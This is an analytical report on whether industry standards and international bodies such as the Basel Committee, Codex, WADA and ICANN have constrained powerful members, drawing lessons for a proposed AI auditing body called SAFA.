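In 1991 the US offshore regulator wanted to require oil companies to adopt safety management programmes, which are written systems for finding hazards, maintaining equipment and training workers. The American Petroleum Institute (API) asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard. The regulator agreed and helped draft the standard, which API published in 1993 as voluntary guidance. When the regulator proposed compulsory programmes again in 2006 and 2009, API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record and that voluntary programmes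 worked better.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling millions of barrels of oil. That October, the US government made safety management programmes compulsory, 19 years after they were first proposed, and based them on the American Petroleum Institute's own standard.

An earlier rule might not have prevented the explosion, and API's opposition was not the only reason regulation was weak. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that voters and politicians had also pushed the offshore regulator towards the industry and given it aims that were hard to combine. Still, API openly opposed a compulsory rule for years, and its offer to write a standard helped to postpone one. An industry standard can thus delay a law even if the standard is sensible.

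The national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API) had undermined its work on safety standards. It recommended that the industry set up a safety body separate from API, as American nuclear companies had done. In 2011 API instead created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and the board represents companies and industry associations but not workers.

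The centre later gained a public role. From 2013, federal rules required companies to have outside auditors check their safety programmes, and in 2015 the regulator approved the centre as the only body that could accredit those auditors. SAFA's planners want SAFA to have a very similar power over AI auditors, but without a regulator above it.

The centre did some good by setting standards that made later audits more consistent. In the first round, auditors had used such different methods that the regulator could not tell how well many of the programmes worked. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine said the centre was making important contributions to safety.

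The audits did not show whether drilling had become safer. In the third round, more than 60% of the deficiencies concerned the same five subjects as before, including maintenance and hazard analysis. The regulator published little about the results between 2015 and 2019, and the few records it released suggest that it mainly penalised companies for missing paperwork. The US Chemical Safety Board warned that without independent checks by the regulator, the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation".

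The government's rules changed what companies had to do, and its 2013 revision added requirements missing from API's standard, including a worker's authority to stop dangerous work. A public authority can therefore use an industry's text and still correct it. But API had prevented compulsory programmes for almost two decades and gave way only after a disaster.

### Industry's share of European AI committees

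Companies also have a large presence on the committees that draft European AI standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of 143 members of the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. About 55% represented companies or consultancies, and about 9% civil society.

The industry share is more than twice what the 1993 study of Codex found, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Government officials fill many of the seats at Codex, whereas CEN and CENELEC rely on experts who come through national standards bodies. A consultant may work for a hospital or a ministry as well as a technology company. Civil society's 9% is much higher than the 1% at Codex, but with 143 members it means only about 13 people, who may have to split their time between several working groups.

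Companies can shape a draft more easily when they hold a majority of seats, particularly if their experts can attend every meeting. But they can also influence standards without a majority. The large banks had no seats on the Basel Committee when they won the right to use their own models.

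## Whether Basel and Codex have constrained powerful states

Neither the Basel Committee nor the Codex Alimentarius Commission can fine a member that ignores its standards, so banks that lose an argument in Basel can still lobby at home. The Basel Committee relies on its members to criticise one another's rules, while Codex depends on trade disputes at the WTO. A case in which this pressure made the United States or the European Union accept a result it had resisted would be good evidence that these bodies can constrain powerful states.

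### How members grade one another's bank rules

In 2012 the Basel Committee began its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, in which members check whether each other's rules match the Basel standards. The committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current procedure, which takes about a year. The country under review first assesses itself. The secretary general then picks a team leader, usually a committee member from elsewhere, and the secretariat picks experts from other members.

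The experts compare the country's rules with the Basel text line by line and estimate how much each difference could affect banks' capital. A second team reviews their draft. The full committee then approves the report and publishes it with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant.

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) said it changed the name to make the order of the grades clearer. The old name was confusing because it sounded worse than "non-compliant", but the new one also sounds milder. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* lists the next reports on the EU and the United States, about limits on banks' borrowing, as due in the second quarter of 2027.

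The assessors review only the written rules, not how well supervisors enforce them. A strict rule in one area does not usually make up for a weak one in another, so a country that requires more capital overall can still get a poor grade.

Much of the programme's influence comes before publication. An assessed country sees a draft with provisional grades about three months before publication and has a few weeks to change its rules, so it can correct a fault and improve its grade before the public learns of the provisional one.

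Brazil, China, Singapore and Switzerland all amended their rules during their assessments in 2013. All four received the top grade, as did Australia and Canada in 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). The grades therefore understate what the programme achieved. But many of the amendments were small corrections or clarifications, and there is little sign that the governments had resisted them. Regulators may have welcomed foreign colleagues' help in finding unclear definitions.

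The Basel Committee checks less carefully what countries do after a review. When Brazil, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland reported on their later improvements, it published their accounts without evaluating them, according to *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015).

### The grades of December 2014

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant overall. This was the lowest grade any member had received so far, according to Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards*. Of the 14 parts of the rules, eight were graded compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. Mark Zelmer, a Canadian regulator, led the assessment team of six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States.

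The EU's worst grade was for derivatives. Suppose an airline signs a contract with a bank that fixes the price of its fuel for two years. If the airline's finances get worse, the contract is worth less to the bank, because the airline may be unable to pay. Basel III required banks to hold capital against such losses. EU lawmakers exempted contracts with many ordinary companies, pension funds and governments, because they feared that banks would pass the cost on to these customers.

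The EU also let banks hold about 24% less capital for loans to small companies. The assessors called this a departure from "the letter and the spirit" of the standard, whatever the economic reasons for it.

The assessors depended on the EU for much of their evidence. The European Banking Authority gave them only summarised figures, to protect banks' anonymity, and they accepted the quality of those figures in good faith. The assessed country has to show that a difference from the Basel standard is unimportant, so it has a reason to supply data but also to choose it carefully.

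The United States did better. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* rates seven of 13 parts of its capital rules compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant. The overall grade was largely compliant because, Reuters (2014) reported, the committee thought the differences from the Basel standards had little effect on financial stability and gave American banks no big competitive advantage.

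### What the EU changed and what it kept

The EU corrected several faults during the review and listed others it intended to address, but it kept the derivatives exemption and the discount for small companies. In its published reply, the EU praised the assessors' rigour but argued that changing the law on derivatives was hard to justify while the committee was reconsidering its own standard. This was a reasonable argument for waiting, but the EU has since made major revisions to its capital law in 2019 and 2024 and kept the exemption both times. In 2019 it also extended the discount to larger loans.

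Meanwhile, the Basel standard moved towards the EU's rules. The assessors had faulted the EU for splitting a mortgage into a well-secured part, which needed little capital, and a riskier remainder. The 2017 version of the standard lets countries do this, so the EU could now comply on mortgages without giving up its method. It also gives some loans to small companies a lower risk weight. Other members may have wanted these changes too, so they don't prove that the committee gave in to the EU.

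Even without Basel, the EU would almost certainly have raised capital requirements after the 2008 crisis, because its taxpayers had just rescued many banks. The requirements might have been lower in some countries and higher in others, since Britain and Sweden wanted stricter rules than some of their partners. The Basel text probably gave the EU a common starting point, which would explain why most parts of the EU's capital law matched it.

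It is much harder to credit the 2014 grade with any important change. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that better compliance was in the EU's long-term interest and that the European Central Bank could act before lawmakers did. But most large EU banks already held much more capital than the Basel minimum, so a bad grade for the EU's rules gave investors little reason to avoid those banks.

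### The last part of Basel III in the United States

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, which limited banks' use of internal models and introduced new calculations for trading losses and for operational risks such as fraud and lawsuits. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

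US agencies did not publish a proposal until July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by 19%, according to *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026). Some of this increase went beyond what Basel required.

The banks responded with an unusually public campaign, running television advertisements that warned families would pay more to borrow, and prepared to sue. Housing groups and politicians from both parties also objected, some because they worried about mortgages for poorer households. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a reduced plan with an increase of about 9%, but the agencies never formally proposed it. GlobalMarkets' *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* attributes the retreat to lobbyists and notes that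 it came before President Trump had any influence.

Michelle Bowman, whom Trump chose, took over Barr's supervisory role in 2025. In March 2026 the agencies proposed a new package that would lower capital requirements. A bank that had to hold $100 billion of the highest-quality capital would have needed about $119 billion under the 2023 proposal and $109 billion under the 2024 plan. Under the 2026 package it would need about $95 billion.

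The 2026 figure combines several changes. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff estimate that the proposals would cut capital requirements for the largest banks by 2.4%, or by 4.8% with planned changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in a severe recession. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) attributes a 3.8% cut to one proposal alone, which would reduce the extra capital that the most systemically important banks must hold.

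If that change cuts requirements by 3.8% and the proposals together cut them by 2.4%, the Basel part must raise them by about 1.4%. The agencies were therefore planning to put a slightly stricter version of the Basel calculations into American rules while cutting other requirements by more.

Whether the proposal complies with Basel depends on whether one compares total capital or individual provisions. Federal Reserve staff told the governors that it would require more capital overall than the Basel standard. One reason is that it would stop banks from using internal models for credit risk, which the standard still allows for many loans. But Barr found more than 20 important places where the proposal was weaker than the standard.

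For example, Basel lets a bank use its own model to calculate capital for trading losses but sets a floor based on a standard calculation. The American proposal removes the floor and makes the standard calculation a ceiling, so a bank whose model produces a higher figure could hold only the standard amount. Staff and Barr could both be right, and the committee could still give the United States a poor grade, because the programme does not allow strict parts to offset weak ones.

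Bowman defended the departures as ordinary adaptations to American law and markets. She added that if the committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part. The same statement from a Singaporean regulator would carry less weight, because the committee could manage without Singapore.

The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports that the board approved the package for public comment by six votes to one, with Barr against. Semafor reported that banks were largely satisfied but would ask for further reductions. The Federal Reserve expected the package, combined with an earlier change to limits on borrowing, to lower capital requirements across the banking system by about $117 billion. Its staff thought this would make bank failures only slightly more likely. *Courting Crisis*, by Kress and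 two colleagues, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

The proposal also set no date by which banks had to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December, when the United States was almost four years late, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

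Without the Basel agreement, Trump's regulators would probably still have cut capital requirements but would have had less reason to introduce new calculations for trading and operational risk at the same time. The agreement also gave the 2023 regulators a reason to act, but so did the failure of Silicon Valley Bank that March. Basel seems to have influenced what the planned American rules would measure more than how much capital they would require.

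### Other members wait for the Americans

The American delay also affected countries that had been more willing to comply. British regulators postponed their version of the rules in September 2024 and again in January 2025, this time to January 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. The EU applied most of its version in January 2025 but twice delayed the part on trading losses, also to January 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage.

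Canada had adopted the rules early. In February 2025 it suspended further increases in its limit on internal models until it knew more about other countries' plans. Switzerland went ahead with the full package in January 2025.

These delays were understandable, because banks in London and Frankfurt compete directly with New York banks to trade bonds for large clients. But they show that pressure between members can also weaken a standard. Barr warned that a much weaker American version could start a "race to the bottom". So far the other members have kept the agreement itself and mostly delayed their rules or limited their effects, so the damage is smaller than he warned it could be.

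### Beef hormones and the WTO

The EU has banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989, and does not let its own farmers use them either. The ban hurt American exporters because most cattle on large American feedlots received hormones. The United States retaliated immediately with 100% tariffs on about $100 million of European goods a year, before Codex had a standard for these hormones and before the WTO existed.

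Codex members refused to adopt a hormone standard in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement made Codex standards much more useful in trade disputes, they adopted one for five hormones in a secret ballot, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The EU had wanted Codex to take no action. The standard set residue limits for two synthetic hormones and declared limits unnecessary for three natural ones if farmers used them properly.

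The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle at the WTO in 1996. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ban broke the SPS Agreement because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU had general evidence that the hormones could cause cancer, but had not examined the danger from hormone residues in the meat.

One scientist advising the WTO panel had tried to estimate that danger. He thought about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases might come from eating beef treated with oestrogen. The appeal body found this insufficient because he had not based it on his own studies of the residues in such beef. Even if he was right, governments could reasonably disagree about whether one case per million women justified a ban.

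The WTO gave the EU until May 1999 to comply, but the EU kept the ban. Arbitrators then authorised the United States to impose tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, less than the $202 million it had requested. They authorised Canada to do the same for goods worth 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The United States chose a 100% tariff on products such as Roquefort cheese, foie gras and truffles.

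The cost fell on cheesemakers and other exporters, few of whom had anything to do with beef, and on their American customers. The EU itself did not have to pay a fine, and the sum involved was less than 0.1% of its goods exports to the United States that year, so European governments could easily keep a popular ban.

The EU tried to strengthen its case. It commissioned 17 studies and in 2003 passed a new law that banned one hormone permanently and five others provisionally. It said it now complied, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their tariffs. In 2008, after twelve years of litigation, the appeal body said it could not decide whether the new ban was legal. It also found that the panel had treated the EU unfairly by consulting two scientists who had helped write the international assessments in dispute.

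The two sides then made a deal in 2009. The EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef duty-free, a quota later raised to 45,000, as long as it came from cattle not treated with hormones. The United States reduced its tariffs and ended the last of them in 2011. Other countries could use the quota too, and Australia and Uruguay took a growing share. After the United States began a process that could have restored the tariffs, the EU agreed in 2019 to reserve 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years. American ranchers still have to raise cattle without hormones to sell under the quota.

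### How much the Codex vote mattered

The 1995 standard probably made little difference to the outcome. The United States had retaliated on a similar scale in 1989 without it. At the WTO, the first panel held that the EU's rules had to conform to Codex unless the EU could justify stricter ones, but the Appellate Body gave governments more freedom. It ruled against the EU because the EU lacked a risk assessment, which the SPS Agreement requires for a stricter measure whether or not Codex has a standard.

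The best evidence comes from a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The EU banned it along with the other five and lost on it too, even though Codex had no standard for it in the 1990s.

The SPS Agreement mattered more. It gave the United States a legal way to retaliate, though for little more than half the amount it had requested. It also forced the EU to commission research and rewrite its law. The 1998 ruling, like the shrimp ruling against the United States, made a powerful government follow a better procedure without making it give up its policy.

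The quota is the strongest evidence that the EU had to make a concession. The EU admitted beef that competed with its own farmers' products, which it probably would not have done without the dispute. But the United States got this deal because its tariffs could hurt European exporters. A small country could have won the same ruling, but its tariffs on European goods might have hurt its own shoppers more than they hurt the EU.

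Codex has not had much visible effect on American domestic rules either, as the higher American limit for ractopamine in pork shows.

### Whether peer review moves only smaller members

The Basel grades seem to support the view that peer review works on small and medium-sized countries but not on the largest. Switzerland and Singapore amended their rules and received the top grade. The EU kept its most important exceptions, and the United States had not adopted its own modified version of the 2017 agreement by the start of December 2026.

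However, size doesn't explain everything. China, which has some of the world's largest banks, also changed its rules. Britain, a middling member, received only the second-best grade for two other standards in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

A country's need for foreign approval may matter more. China had joined the Basel Committee only in 2009 and wanted its banks to expand abroad, so it had good reason to reassure foreign supervisors. American banks were already established in most of the markets they cared about. Barr argued that adopting Basel III would still help show foreign regulators that American banks faced strong rules, but his colleagues did not seem worried that those regulators would turn the banks away.

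Some countries can also change their rules more easily than others. Singapore's regulator can amend its own capital rules, whereas the EU's main requirements are in a law that the European Parliament and national governments have to agree on. This may explain some of the EU's delay, but not the US delay, because US agencies write their own capital rules.

Defenders of peer review can reply that even the largest members had to explain themselves. The EU published a detailed answer to the assessors. At the Federal Reserve's meeting, staff and governors had to discuss where the American proposal differed from the international agreement, and Barr could count the differences because there was an agreed text. Without that text, the public would have found it much harder to see which protections the regulators were weakening.

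This is a benefit, but explanations did not change the most important decisions. The EU kept its derivatives exemption after explaining it, and Barr lost the vote six to one. The beef dispute imposed a cost on EU exporters, but the EU was willing to let them bear it. In none of these cases did a powerful member clearly accept the main result it had resisted, although the beef quota comes fairly close.

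Peer review had the least effect on the members that mattered most, the EU and the United States. In 2014 they were home to 22 of the world's 30 most systemically important banks, according to the World Economic Forum. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If governments graded one another's AI rules, Britain, Brazil and Japan might well improve theirs to earn a better grade. That would do little to control the most capable models unless the American and Chinese developers needed access to those countries' markets.

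## Whether WADA and ICANN have constrained powerful members

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) could threaten Russia with a far greater loss than the Basel Committee could threaten the United States with, because Russia could not stage its own Olympic Games. ICANN has similar leverage over the companies that run domain endings, because they need a contract with it. As before, the test is whether a body's own procedure made a party it depended on accept a result that the party had openly resisted.

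### Russia's doping scheme

In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about organised doping in Russian athletics. Its main witnesses were the runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly. Vitaly had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, and had first approached WADA in 2010. After the broadcast WADA appointed an independent commission, which confirmed many of the allegations in November 2015. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with its Code that month.

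The following May, Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, told the New York Times how the scheme had worked at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. At night, staff passed athletes' samples through a hole in the laboratory wall to security officers, who opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. The staff then swapped in clean urine from the same athletes. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA asked to investigate, concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in the cover-ups or benefited from them.

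WADA had to leave most of the consequences of its 2015 finding to sports organisations. It urged the International Olympic Committee (IOC) to keep Russia out of the 2016 Games. The IOC instead let each sport's federation decide, and more than 250 Russians competed.

### The 2018 standard and the Moscow data

WADA gained stronger powers on 1 April 2018, when its International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories took effect. The standard classifies compliance failures by seriousness and sets penalties to match. A signatory may lose some WADA privileges for a minor failure, while a critical one can lead to fines, a ban on hosting events and exclusion from the Olympics. The IOC and the other signatories must apply the final penalty, including any that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has decided after a dispute.

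Before WADA first used these powers against Russia, it made a compromise that many athletes opposed. It had told Russia to accept McLaren's findings publicly and to open the Moscow laboratory. In September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA although Russia had done neither in full. Beckie Scott, who chaired WADA's athlete committee, resigned from the panel that had recommended the reinstatement.

Under the terms of the reinstatement, Russia had to hand over the laboratory's data by 31 December 2018 and, by 30 June 2019, complete any re-analysis of samples that WADA required. WADA's announcement, *WADA to access data in Moscow Laboratory next week*, describes these as critical requirements under the new standard.

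Russia missed the first deadline, and WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019. They compared it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower and found "significant deletions and/or alterations", some made that month, as Jiwani reports in *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years*. Somebody had also planted false messages in the data to incriminate Rodchenkov, according to Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes*.

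Critics of the reinstatement were right that Russia could not be trusted, but the compromise was more useful than they expected. It gave WADA the data and made tampering with it a serious breach. The data is still leading to cases. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency announced penalties, based partly on the data, for four Russian rowers (*The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*).

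### Four years reduced to two

WADA's executive committee voted unanimously on 9 December 2019 to exclude Russia for four years. Russia could not fly its flag at the Olympics or world championships, or bid for the 2032 Games. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they could show they had no part in the non-compliance of RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency. According to the law firm DLA Piper, RUSADA also had to pay WADA's costs since January 2019 and a fine of up to 10% of its 2019 income.

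RUSADA disputed the decision on 27 December, and WADA took the case to CAS on 9 January 2020, according to WADA (2021). Russia's Olympic committee and 43 Russian athletes were among the other parties. WADA had to prove non-compliance only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), which is a lower standard than the one for proving that an athlete doped.

In December 2020 the panel unanimously found RUSADA non-compliant but cut the period of sanctions to two years. It also dropped the requirement that athletes show they were not implicated. Athletes not serving a suspension could compete if their uniforms had no Russian flag and included the words "neutral athlete" (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2020). The uniforms could say "Russia" if the neutral wording was equally prominent, according to DW's *Russia Olympic ban upheld, but reduced to 2 years* (2020).

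The Court of Arbitration for Sport panel in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) thought a four-year exclusion would be disproportionate and wanted young Russians to take part in clean international sport. It was reasonable to spare athletes who had done nothing wrong. But the panel also explained that the consequences were not sanctions against athletes, because they did not respond to any breach by the athletes. That makes the lighter treatment harder to justify, since the measures were meant for RUSADA and the state behind it, and a change of uniform would barely affect either. Global Athlete (2020), which campaigns for athletes' rights, called the neutral status a "farcical façade".

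Russian athletes could still compete at major events despite the ban. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, they competed under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee and won 71 medals, including 20 golds. Russia's footballers played under their own flag at that summer's European Championship, which the ban did not cover, and St Petersburg hosted some of the matches.

### Russia changes its law

The exclusion ended in December 2022, but WADA still treated RUSADA as non-compliant, this time because Russian law conflicted with the Code. Russia also challenged this finding at CAS. In June 2026 President Putin signed amendments that brought the law into line, as Балакирев reports in *Антидопинговое законодательство в РФ приведено в соответствие с кодексом WADA* for the state broadcaster. The law now requires Russian anti-doping work to follow the Code.

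Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said in August that the country was ending the arbitration with a settlement and that RUSADA could regain its status in the autumn (Балакирев, 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*). Russia had resisted a private foundation's demand for years and then changed its own legislation to meet it, which is better evidence of constraint than the two-year exclusion.

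Other events probably helped. The IOC had suspended Russia's Olympic committee in 2023 for a separate reason, its recognition of sports councils in occupied parts of Ukraine (Global News, *Russia at the Olympics?*). It provisionally lifted that suspension in July 2026. Other organisations had already begun to readmit Russians, who won eight gold medals at the Winter Paralympics in March (Garvey 2026, *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC’s Provisional Ban Lift?*). Russia therefore had more reason to comply fully in 2026 than when the war would have kept its teams out even if it had complied.

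A new law also doesn't prove that Russia has stopped protecting its athletes. RUSADA's head said in September that WADA's experts were unwilling to carry out an audit in Russia because they feared for their safety (Lenta.ru, *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России*, 2026). In late November WADA's president, Witold Bańka, called his trust in RUSADA "very low" and wanted the International Testing Agency to test Russians as often as possible (Lenta.ru, *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе*, 2026).

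### The Chinese swimmers

In early January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that athletes may not use at any time. Most were staying at the same hotel for a domestic competition. Investigators later reported traces of the drug in the hotel kitchen, and China's anti-doping agency concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food. It did not suspend them or announce the positive tests, and several won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer.

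WADA received the decision in June 2021 and could have appealed to CAS. Its scientists thought contamination was plausible because the amounts were tiny and some swimmers tested positive on one day and negative on another. Pandemic restrictions kept investigators from visiting the hotel. Outside lawyers advised WADA that it would probably lose, so it let the decision stand.

These are reasonable grounds for not appealing, but they don't explain the silence. WADA's rules normally require a provisional suspension after a positive test for this drug. Even an athlete who proves contamination usually loses her result from the competition where she gave the sample, and the case becomes public. None of that happened in this case. Steptoe, an American law firm, writes that WADA did not even tell its executive board about the case.

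The public learned of the tests in April 2024 from the New York Times and ARD, the broadcaster that had exposed the Russian scheme. Within days WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no sign of favouritism and considered the decision reasonable.

Critics objected that WADA had chosen both Cottier as reviewer and the questions he would answer. Those questions did not require him to find out how a heart drug got into a hotel kitchen or whether similar cases existed elsewhere. He had also spent his career in Vaud, the Swiss canton where the IOC and many sports federations have their headquarters, but that is a weak reason to doubt his honesty. The narrowness of the questions is a better objection, because WADA could have acted reasonably on an incomplete file.

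WADA took a different course with the American sprinter Erriyon Knighton, who tested positive for a steroid in March 2024. A US tribunal blamed contaminated oxtail and imposed no ban, and the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) did not appeal. WADA and World Athletics appealed, and CAS banned him for four years. In December 2026 WADA announced that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had dismissed his appeal, according to the Chinese state news agency (张, 2026).

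The comparison does not prove that WADA favours China. Traces of the same drug in 23 swimmers, most of them staying at the same hotel, are stronger evidence of contamination than one sprinter's account of a meal. But a swimmer who finished behind one of the 23 could not make CAS compare the evidence.

China never had to accept an outcome it resisted, so this episode is not an example of WADA constraining a powerful member. If the contamination explanation is true, there may have been little to punish beyond the missed procedures. The journalists did make WADA explain itself in public after it had kept quiet for almost three years.

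### American dues

The US government responded by withholding its WADA dues. Even before the Chinese case, the first Trump administration had wanted reforms after the Russian scandal. In 2020 a government study concluded that Americans were not getting their money's worth, and Congress then gave the White House drug policy office discretion to withhold the dues, according to KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*. The US contributes more than any other government and twice as much as Canada, the second-largest contributor.

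The Biden administration withheld $3,624,983 from WADA for 2024, and the Trump administration withheld $3,842,482 for 2025 and $3,957,756 for 2026. The debt is now $11,425,221, based on figures in Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026).

The new budget is 8.5% above the 2026 forecast, which implies that WADA expected to spend about $51.9 million in 2026. The missing American payment for that year is about 7.6% of that amount. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so if it also withheld the matching amount, the gap would double to about 15%.

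WADA can take away a non-paying government's seats under its statutes. The United States lost its place on the executive committee on 1 January 2025, and with it a vote on the reforms it wanted. The statutes do not allow WADA to punish American athletes for the debt, as *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* points out. WADA has considered a stronger rule that could keep officials of non-paying countries away from major events, which might have excluded American officials from the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. The executive committee put off a decision in March 2026.

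Congress has made the dispute harder to settle. A spending law signed in February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but blocks payment until outside auditors have reviewed the agency (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). WADA refused the audit (Associated Press, *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*). Its president, Witold Bańka, argued that WADA already had strong auditing and that no government could attach conditions to its dues. The head of the White House drug policy office replied that the United States would not be "bullied or manipulated" into paying (WTOP, 2026).

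WADA and the United States mean different things by an audit. WADA says accountants examine its financial statements every year (eNCA, *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*). The United States wants an audit of WADA's operations, including how it handles cases like that of the swimmers (The Japan Times, 2025). The American request is fair, because an annual check of the accounts would not reveal whether WADA should have appealed. WADA's resistance is also understandable. If it gave way to its largest government funder, other governments could attach their own conditions, and some might want less testing.

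WADA said in February that it remained financially strong. By November its risk and audit committee considered finances WADA's biggest risk, and WADA had already cut some of its research grants for the year. Russia hasn't paid since 2023 either, and says sanctions stop its banks from sending the money. WADA could still raise its budget for 2027, mainly because other governments contributed more. WADA's director general said he and the US government had exchanged letters in the two weeks before the November meetings.

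After three years of dispute, the United States has neither paid nor obtained its audit. WADA's resistance suggests that a body can survive pressure from its largest government funder if that funder provides less than a tenth of its income. The Knighton case suggests that WADA still challenges lenient American decisions despite the dispute.

### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the engineers who write internet standards, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry (PIR) to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. PIR runs .org, which then had about 10.5 million domain names. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices only months earlier, so charities feared that the new owner would charge them more to recover its money.

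ICANN had reasons to let the sale go ahead. PIR paid it fees on every .org name, and the sale would have given the Internet Society, an old ally, a large endowment. A former ICANN chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was advising Ethos. Hundreds of non-profits protested, but in December ICANN said it "does not have the authority" to act, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*.

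The sale was a change of control, so PIR's contract required ICANN's consent, which ICANN could withhold if doing so was reasonable. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records that ICANN staff sent PIR questions on 9 December 2019, 19 February 2020 and 3 April 2020. ICANN published the questions and as much of each answer as PIR allowed. In response to the last set, PIR revised its public commitments, which included a limit on price rises.

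California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had asked ICANN for documents in January. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale and warned that his office would take whatever action it needed to protect non-profits. His opinion carried particular weight because his office supervises California public benefit corporations such as ICANN.

Fifteen days later the Board refused consent. It found that the sale would create "unacceptable uncertainty" over the future of .org (iTnews, *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital*). It objected to replacing a non-profit owner with one that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt PIR would have had to carry. Ethos called the decision a "dangerous precedent", and Murphy (2020) expected it to shock many in the industry (*“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

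It is hard to separate the effect of ICANN's procedure from that of Attorney General Becerra's pressure. ICANN sent its first questions before he became involved, and they gave the Board detailed grounds for a refusal. Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) credits both the protesters and Becerra. ICANN might have refused without his letter, particularly once it had studied the debt.

The timing makes that less likely, though. ICANN at first denied that it had any authority, and observers were still surprised when it used that authority five months later. Domain Name Wire suggests that the Board may have weighed the risk of a lawsuit from Ethos against the risk of one from Becerra. His letter gave directors a reason to use their contractual power to refuse, much as the .xxx ruling helped an earlier Board to approve that domain, and his threat probably decided the outcome.

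The Board left PIR free to reapply if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion into a for-profit company. PIR has not reapplied, and it still runs .org as a non-profit. ICANN's users had no vote on the sale, and the protest might have achieved much less if ICANN had been set up somewhere with no public official overseeing charities.

### Which pressures SAFA's founders would feel

| Episode | Did the body depend on the party? | Did the party resist? | Did the result stand? | Did the body's procedure cause it? |
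|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and WADA | Yes, for dues and testing in Russia | Yes, twice at CAS | A reduced exclusion stood, and Russia later changed its law | Largely, although journalists exposed the scheme |
| China and WADA | Yes, for testing in China | It had nothing to resist, because WADA did not appeal | China's own decision stood | No |
| United States and WADA | Yes, for its largest government contribution | Yes | It lost its seats but still has not paid | The statutes cost it the seats but could not make it pay |
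| .org sale and ICANN | Yes, for fees and cooperation | Yes | Yes | Partly, with a push from the attorney general |

**Exclusion** had the greatest effect on a state, because Russia wanted to return to competitions that it could not replace. SAFA would have little such power over Google, OpenAI and Anthropic unless their customers, insurers or governments insisted on its approval. A ban could also be as mild as the one in Tokyo. A developer would have little reason to change a model if SAFA withdrew its certificate but let the developer sell it under another label.

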